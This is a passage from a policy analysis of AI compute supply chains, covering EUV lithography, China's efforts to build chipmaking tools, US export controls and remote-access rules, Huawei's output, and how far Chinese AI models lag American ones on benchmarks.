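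Materials come from more places. Three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. China mines the most raw silicon, but Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon China uses, according to Liu. Restrictions on materials can wear off. Liu gives the example of South Korea, which built up its own suppliers after Japan limited exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019.

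### China's attempt to build its own EUV machine

No EUV machine has ever been sold to China, which is trying to build its own. In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype (republished in Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The official target is to produce working chips by 2028. People close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, and the main obstacle is precision optics of the kind Zeiss makes.

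In autumn 2026 a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, exhibited a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair without switching it on. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts. Early versions of one ASML production model delivered 125 to 150 watts, which was still far too little for high-volume manufacturing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao seems to measure power where the light is created, while ASML measures it further along, after some has been lost.

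Langdao promises a commercial product in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects the announcements are meant partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless.

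These dates conflict less than they seem to because they mark different milestones. A light source is only one component, and a machine that breaks down every day can still make a working chip, but a chipmaker needs machines that run reliably for years. As a rough guide, ASML's early machines ran at up to 11 watts in 2012, and volume production followed about seven years later. If the Chinese programme is now at a similar stage, the same pace would bring it to volume production around 2033. China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works, but it has to make its own version of the mirrors ASML buys from Zeiss.

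China is further along with older equipment. In July 2026 it began limited production of its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Huawei is also trying to get more out of DUV by packing circuits more densely and shortening the connections between them. Huawei's target is to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), but density alone would not give it the memory it needs.

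### Most cuts take effect late

If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines tomorrow, TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it has. New machines take months to install and adjust, so output would still rise for a while as the last ones delivered came into use, and then capacity would stop growing.

The eventual effect could still be large. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and because the stock tripled that year, about 13 million of them were new. If production had then stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would have reached about 47 million after two years, compared with 180 million if it had kept tripling. In practice the gap would open more slowly, because each new generation of chips gets more computing power from the same number of wafers, and TSMC could move production from phone chips to AI chips, which use many of the same machines.

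Governments that want faster results could also withdraw ASML's engineers from customers' factories, where they work alongside the machines. Some repairs depend on skills that people learn only from experience, so existing factories would lose output as machines broke down, though it is hard to say how quickly.

Stopping the supply of finished chips works faster, whether the cut is at TSMC, the memory makers or the packaging lines. But Epoch AI estimates that chips are first used in a data centre one to two quarters after they are sold. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, only about 12 to 16 million were running. If all sales had stopped then, the operating stock would still have grown by 25% to 67% over the following months as the rest came into service. It would then have stayed flat before slowly shrinking as chips failed.

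Only a cut at the data centre takes effect immediately. A government can order an operator to shut down a site or a cloud company to stop renting chips to a particular customer. Because 72% of AI compute is in the United States, the US government holds most of this power. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop American compute from growing, but they cannot switch off the chips that American companies already run.

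### Other users would lose chips first

Even if the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, frontier developers could keep expanding by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers together had under half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, including about 20% to 30% of the total held by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

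If frontier developers held 30% of the compute and outbid everyone else for the remaining 70%, their compute would grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If their compute had been tripling each year, they could sustain that growth for about 13 months (log 3.3 / log 3 = 1.1 years). The table shows the results for other shares and for OpenAI's recent fourfold annual growth.

| Share held at the start | Largest possible increase | Months of growth at 3x a year | Months of growth at 4x a year |
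|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5x | 18 | 14 |
| 30% | 3.3x | 13 | 10 |
| 50% | 2x | 8 | 6 |

These figures are upper bounds on what developers could gain this way. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it to choose the advertisements and videos that earn their money, so they would be reluctant to give it up, especially to a rival. About a tenth of the world's compute is in China, where American developers can't rent it. Many of the remaining chips are older, committed to long contracts or scattered across sites too small for a large training run. Bidding would also push up prices long before developers had bought everything. Chips already sold but not yet running would give developers some extra growth, equivalent to roughly two to six months at threefold growth if they kept the same share.

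OpenAI and Anthropic also have less room to expand by outbidding other users for existing chips, because they have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of world compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Within five years they use about 80%, which leaves little to gain by outbidding others. A halt to chip production later in the decade would therefore affect the frontier more quickly than an earlier halt.

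Developers are already bidding against each other for AI chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. The deal moved chips from one frontier developer to another without increasing their combined supply, but it shows how much a developer with fast-growing revenue will pay to avoid a shortage.

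### The Hormuz crisis and the memory shortage

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026 disrupted the supply of raw inputs for chipmaking. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, nearly stopped, cutting off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers and keep other gases away from them. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose about 70%, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas. The Gulf is also a major source of bromine, another chipmaking input, according to Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*.

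In April Epoch AI predicted that AI chip production would probably continue even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, or around 3% of its revenue, and its operating margin was above 50%, so it would still make money if power prices rose tenfold. Taiwan and South Korea might have to ration electricity, but Epoch expected them to cut off chip factories last.

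The argument about helium is similar. By one estimate, the semiconductor industry uses 24% of the world's helium, and about two thirds of the supply remained available. Chipmakers could therefore have met all their needs by outbidding other users, such as operators of MRI machines, as long as they could get the gas to their factories. Epoch's author admits to knowing little about helium and wrote only about six weeks into the war, so the forecast deserves some caution. But the economic reasoning is sound, because a shortage of a cheap input hits the least profitable users first, and few manufacturers are as profitable as AI chipmakers.

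Memory has become scarce because AI companies want so much of it. From late 2025 manufacturers moved production towards high-bandwidth memory, leaving less of the ordinary memory that goes into phones and computers. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would abandon its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply larger customers. Although buyers of AI chips were squeezing out other customers, the shortage still limits how fast AI compute can grow, because there are only three suppliers and they need years to build new factories.

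### If Taiwan stopped exporting chips

Losing Taiwan's chips would be far more serious because buyers would have no comparable supply elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of GDP, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which Jacobs cites, forecast an 11% fall in US output if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that without earlier investment in factories elsewhere, there are "generally no good options" for responding.

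Epoch AI's estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States comes from input-output tables, which list how much each industry buys from every other. Epoch can use these tables to trace chips from the factory into phones or cars, and to model how a shock in Taiwan, or a separation of the American and Chinese economies, would affect each country. Because the estimate covers the whole economy, China's higher exposure does not necessarily mean that its AI developers would suffer more than American ones.

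The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would cut everyone off from Taiwanese chips, but that China's own factories would be hard to stop without bombing them. American developers depend on Taiwan for almost all their new chips, while China makes some of its own, although far fewer and less advanced ones. A cut-off would therefore slow the growth of American AI compute more sharply than China's.

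Losing Taiwan would not quickly put China ahead. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and those chips would keep running. Huawei's output is so small that China would need years to catch up, even if its factories escaped a blockade and could still import memory and materials. Losing Taiwan would slow frontier AI worldwide more than any other supply shock, but the loss of life and money rules it out as a policy.

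### China's control of minerals

China can restrict supplies too. It provides about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Rare earths go into the magnets, lasers and polishing compounds that chip factories use. Gallium matters less to AI processors, which are made of silicon, but power supplies and optical links in data centres contain it.

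Discussions of AI competition often neglect these inputs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the usual focus on chips, models and cloud computing makes the United States look stronger than it is, because those are the things it does best. An AI server also needs circuit boards and many ordinary chips besides its expensive processors. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, adds printed circuit boards to the list of inputs, and China already supplies these for electronics around the world. The report also warns that the United States may come to depend on China for older kinds of chip if cheap Chinese production drives competitors out of business.

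In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, apparently in retaliation for new US restrictions on chip technology. It added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded them that October. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the ban and the October expansion for a year.

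In November 2026 China renewed both suspensions, but for only two months each. The wider rare-earth controls are now paused until 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce with the United States is due to expire, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The ban on gallium and the other materials is suspended until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need licences. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China still bans exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to US military users.

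The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, although the gallium ban was in force for most of that year. This is only weak evidence that the AI industry can do without Chinese minerals, because the ban covered exports to the United States, and the most important factories are in Taiwan. Controls that also reached TSMC, ASML and their suppliers would be a harder test.

In a complete Chinese embargo on rare earths, chipmakers could try to outbid other users, as they did for helium, but much less supply would be left. The Hormuz closure removed a third of the world's helium, while the embargo would remove about nine tenths of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Chipmakers use small amounts, which stockpiles or recycling might cover for a while. They would be most vulnerable to losing an element that has no substitute and almost no source outside China.

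## How much computing power have US export controls kept from China?

At the end of 2025, China probably had AI chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, a tenth of the world's stock. It is hard to say how many more it would have had without US export controls, because the rules changed almost every year, Chinese companies found other sources of computing power, and in 2026 the Chinese government limited imports that the US government had approved.

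### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, as described in its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). They restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and its ability to make them.

Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, designed to fall just below the new limits. The Bureau tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover these chips, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally buy chips close to Nvidia's best for about a year after the controls began. The Bureau also tried to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. By 2026 exporters needed licences for exports to about 40 countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated,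 according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and extended them to more goods made abroad with US technology. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. The memory control has probably become one of the most important, because memory now limits how many AI chips Huawei can make.

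The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which was due to take effect days later. According to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, this meant that data centres could multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they weren't allowed to import.

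The administration also changed its mind about individual chips. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 update, and sales stopped. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in December it allowed sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip.

### Many H200 licences, few deliveries

In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing by default to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began to judge each application separately. The chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government would collect 25% of their value. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance what they thought of the proposed licence conditions and passed their comments to US officials. It is unclear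 whether the department changed anything as a result.

The licensing records became public on 19 November 2026, as announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to China, and the US approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

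An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the approved chips were equivalent to roughly 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce almost exactly that much computing power in 2026. If the chips had arrived, they would have added more than 40% to China's stock.

Few of the more than 879,000 AI chips approved for China by May were shipped. US records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia had delivered none by May, and in July a Commerce Department official said that shipments had begun but were very small. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, from the Ukrainian outlet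 izvestia.kiev.ua. If each chip cost $25,000 to $40,000, those sales would amount to 60,000 to 96,000 chips, or about 7% to 11% of the number approved by May.

Beijing caused part of the shortfall by limiting imports of the H200 to make China less dependent on American technology. The licence conditions and the 25% charge may also have put buyers off. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Whatever the causes, the number of licences is a poor measure of the number of chips in China.

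### Where China's computing power comes from

Chinese companies use legally imported chips, chips made in China, chips smuggled into China in breach of the controls, and chips rented abroad. No outsider can count all of these directly.

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of diverted chips reached China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch also estimates that China had about 10% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then, which gives the same total. This agreement supports the total somewhat, but both estimates come from Epoch and probably share some data.

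The range of estimates for diverted chips is too wide to show whether diversion is a modest supplement to China's computing power or its largest source. If the median is right, China had about 1.34 million H100-equivalents from other sources. Adding the low estimate of diverted chips brings the total to 1.6 million, of which 18% were diverted. Adding the high estimate brings it to 2.9 million, of which 54% were diverted.

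Trade statistics confirm that diversion is large but don't establish its exact size. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being diverted through Malaysia alone.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also counts chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It estimated in October 2026 that remote access to these chips supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and diverted chips about 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The remaining 54% would be legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

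Epoch AI's figure of about a third is higher than 22% partly because it leaves out rented chips. If 24% of the computing power is abroad, 76% is in China, and diverted chips make up 22/76, or 29%, of that. The estimates also cover different dates, so we can conclude little from the small remaining difference.

If the Institute's shares also held at the end of 2025, the 2 million H100-equivalents in China were 76% of the computing power Chinese companies could use. The companies would have rented the rest abroad, about 630,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of about 2.6 million. Rented and diverted chips together would have supplied nearly half of that total.

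| Source of computing power | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Chips diverted to China through 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Diverted chips | 22% | Share of computing power available to China in 2026 (Institute for Progress) |
| Remote access | 24% | Same |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 54% | Same, by subtraction |
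| Huawei's chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents | Production in 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| Licensed Nvidia chips | about 60,000 to 96,000 | Sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026, at an assumed $25,000 to $40,000 each |

Counting compute by owner would give yet another result. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it is outside the United States. A Chinese company may use chips that a Singaporean company owns and keeps in Malaysia. Access matters most for judging what Chinese developers can train, but location matters more for judging what the US government can cut off, because it has much less power over chips that are already in China.

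Legal imports are the hardest to estimate. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply that its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, so the year's output was at most about 640,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting that and the median for diverted chips from 2 million leaves about 700,000. This remainder must include all the A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold legally, as well as Huawei's earlier chips and those of its Chinese competitors.

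Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a US data centre in Tennessee.

### Why Huawei makes so little

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Counting chips understates Nvidia's lead, because Huawei's chips are less powerful on average. Epoch expects Huawei's output to equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even with the high end of Epoch's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the figure is only 6%.

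Memory is the tightest limit for now. Nvidia's large competitors in memory-intensive work all rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but China's leading memory manufacturer, CXMT, has only recently begun to produce it in quantity. Huawei has adapted by designing two versions of its newest chip, the Ascend 950. The 950PR seems to use slower memory, similar to that in phones, which CXMT can supply in large amounts. It is meant for the stage when a model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT has HBM and suits the next stage, when the model writes its answer piece by piece and has to read its stored numbers from memory repeatedly.

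Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 750,000 of the 950PR chips and 750,000 chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About 240,000 of the chips with HBM use Chinese memory. The other 510,000 depend on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this year. Those 510,000 include most of the more powerful 910Cs, so by a rough calculation they account for over 40% of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

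SMIC, Huawei's manufacturing partner, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it makes its best chips with a 7-nanometre-class process that fits about 113 million transistors into each square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

Huawei could compensate by making each piece of silicon larger, but larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of good pieces is

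Share without defects = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of each piece and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose SMIC has one defect for every five square centimetres. The 910C uses pieces of about 665 square millimetres, and only 26% of them would be free of defects. With the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the 950, the share rises to 45%. The defect rate is invented for this example, but the relationship probably explains why Huawei made the pieces smaller and accepted less computing power per chip. The 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

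By 2028 CXMT should have much more HBM to sell, and Nvidia's HBM supply should go from 73 times Huawei's to 11 times. Meanwhile Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these gaps mean Nvidia would produce about 11 × 9, or roughly 100, times as much computing power as Huawei. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would produce about 1% as much as Nvidia without foreign memory. Even if Huawei also obtained ten times its Chinese supply from abroad, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

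Huawei plans to raise density by stacking layers of processor circuits. Its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack layers in 2028 with a much denser process. Huawei is more competitive in systems that connect many chips. One links 384, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Huawei is also more competitive on price. Its 950DT may cost about half as much as Nvidia's B300, which would give the two chips the same memory speed per dollar. Stacking layers, connecting more chips and charging less don't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

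In some market forecasts, Chinese suppliers nevertheless meet most of China's demand for AI chips within a few years. Both these forecasts and Epoch AI can be right, because a country can become self-sufficient by importing less, and Beijing's limits on the H200 tend to reduce imports. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales were China's only legal imports in 2026, Huawei alone would have supplied at least 90% of the new computing power that China obtained legally inside its borders, while producing less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. A high domestic share is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers have as many chips as they want.

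Epoch AI's forecast also has weaknesses. It depends on how fast CXMT expands, which outsiders know only roughly, and it covers only Huawei among Chinese chipmakers. But even if Chinese output were several times the forecast, it would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's.

### The rule on overseas data centres

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote access to chips. The aim was to bring the rules for renting chips closer to those for shipping them, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau released the rule on 16 November and that it took effect on publication three days later. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to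 obtain a licence, which is why some press reports suggest a later start.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with the computing power of more than about 750 H100 chips. The rule sets this threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000.

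That is a low limit for AI development. Spreading 630,000 H100-equivalents across sites that each stayed below it would take 840 data centres, and these could not be networked together, because the rule counts the combined capacity of linked sites. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes an exemption for systems that recommend products or posts, provided the operator uses the computing power only for that purpose and files a notice with the Bureau.

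A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as requiring licences, with an exception for some approved companies. The Bureau also tightened checks on who designs the chips that foreign factories make and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

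If the Institute for Progress is right, the rule could take away up to a quarter of China's computing power. The actual loss will probably be smaller. The Bureau will judge licence applications case by case, and it isn't clear how it will treat Alibaba and ByteDance, which use rented chips for their ordinary businesses and to develop advanced models. Some people in the industry also expect chips to be diverted from overseas data centres into China, which would offset part of the loss in remote access. The number of US officers who check where chips end up abroad is due to rise from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026.

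Suppliers' early responses suggest they took the rule seriously. Nvidia paused some orders in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it waited for guidance on licences. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre company that provides infrastructure to Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase a day after the rule took effect. Neither event shows that Chinese companies have lost computing power yet, since existing customers can keep their access until February.

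On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" if Washington kept the restrictions, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip curbs among the issues that still threatened relations after the meeting. Despite its threat, China did not reinstate its suspended ban on gallium exports.

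This restraint may reflect how China reads American politics. The Bureau states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Chinese officials attribute the new controls to divisions within the US administration and regard Trump as their best hope of stopping more. The rule is also interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Given the history of the diffusion rule and the H20, there is a real possibility that Washington will soften it.

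### What China would have had without the controls

Licence applications give a rough idea of how many chips the controls withhold. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China in six months, with more combined computing power than China's entire stock at the end of 2025. The Commerce Department had approved about a quarter of them and had refused or not yet decided on the other 2.5 million.

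However, applicants may have asked to export more chips than they expected to sell. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, 3.4 million chips would cost between $85 billion and $136 billion. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent can pay for chips with money from their other businesses, but they would still find it hard to justify spending that much. On the other hand, the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, and without controls Chinese companies would have bought newer ones with more computing power for the money.

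Another estimate starts from the share of the world's chips that China would have bought without the controls. At the end of 2025, China held about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world's stock. With 20% it would have had about 2 million more, and with 30% about 4 million more. These higher shares are assumptions, but they are plausible for a country with several large technology companies and plenty of electricity, and they suggest that the controls had kept a few million H100-equivalents out of China by then. Renting chips abroad would have made up for roughly 630,000 of them. China's 2 million already includes chips diverted in violation of the controls, so the controls would have kept out even more if everyone had obeyed them.

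The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory may matter more in the long run than the ban on selling chips, which becomes less effective if China can make its own. The limits on SMIC and CXMT are the main reason China can't yet make nearly enough, and the effect of those limits grows as Nvidia's chips improve.

Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so when it cannot sell a chip to China, it can usually sell it to someone else, or use the memory and factory time that would have gone into it to make chips for other customers. Companies built many of the data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours with Chinese customers in mind, but they can also rent them to others. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. So while the controls have kept a great deal of computing power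 from China, they have probably left the world total almost unchanged and given American developers a little more of it.

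## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI models?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI models, but nobody can say by how much. On most measures the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about four to eight months, although Chinese developers have far less computing power.

The export controls are a rough natural experiment. Since October 2022, they have restricted which chips Chinese developers can buy, while American developers have been free to buy as many as they could pay for. But the longest record of China's lag, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, starts in 2023, when the controls were already in force, so it cannot show whether the lag grew after they began. The two countries' developers also differ in money, staff and much else besides chips.

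### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later. Epoch also tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It first put their average lag at three months, and puts it at four for the period since January 2026. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, but some of China's best models are closed, so their lag is only an indirect measure of China's position.

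Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. It reports that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier had shrunk from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

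Press reports more often compare scores. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites a Stanford report among those describing China as erasing the American lead this year. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on LiveBench, a public benchmark, at a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November, the gap looked wide again on a different index from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

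| Measure | Models and dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| CAISI's benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 3% (81.1 against 83.4) |
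| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 28% (47 against 65) |

The percentages at the bottom of the table are a poor measure of how far Chinese models lag in time, because scores on different tests rise at different speeds. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method in a way that slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

The estimated lag in months also depends on how it is measured. Models come out in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that comparing a Chinese model with the American model just above it gives too short a lag, while comparing it with the one just below gives too long a lag. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Its lag is five months when compared with Gemini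 3 Pro, which scored about 153, and six and a half months when compared with GPT-5 Pro, which scored about 150. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines. The choice of method can also change Epoch's own estimate for open models, which is a gap of eight points and a lag of four months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months.

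The measures therefore agree on a lag of several months but not on whether it is growing or shrinking.

### Why public benchmarks may understate the gap

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI's put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and its questions may end up in the training text. Public tests also become too easy. When two models both score above 90%, their scores differ by less than 10 points even if one model is much better.

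CAISI combines its results on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds were about 12 times as high (3^(460/200)). On a task where DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and its rerun of GPQA-Diamond reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported.

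The gap also tends to be wider on longer tasks. On short hacking tasks, AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed as well as American models four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It probably also underrates open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

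Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, did better than GLM-5.2 on the same network attack. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a separate test with 41 known flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average. These tests were preliminary and covered only one skill, yet Kimi K3 was beating American rivals on some public rankings in July.

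These comparisons cover only released models. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, said in January 2026 that the gap might actually be widening, because American companies have many unreleased models.

### Signs that scarce chips have held China back

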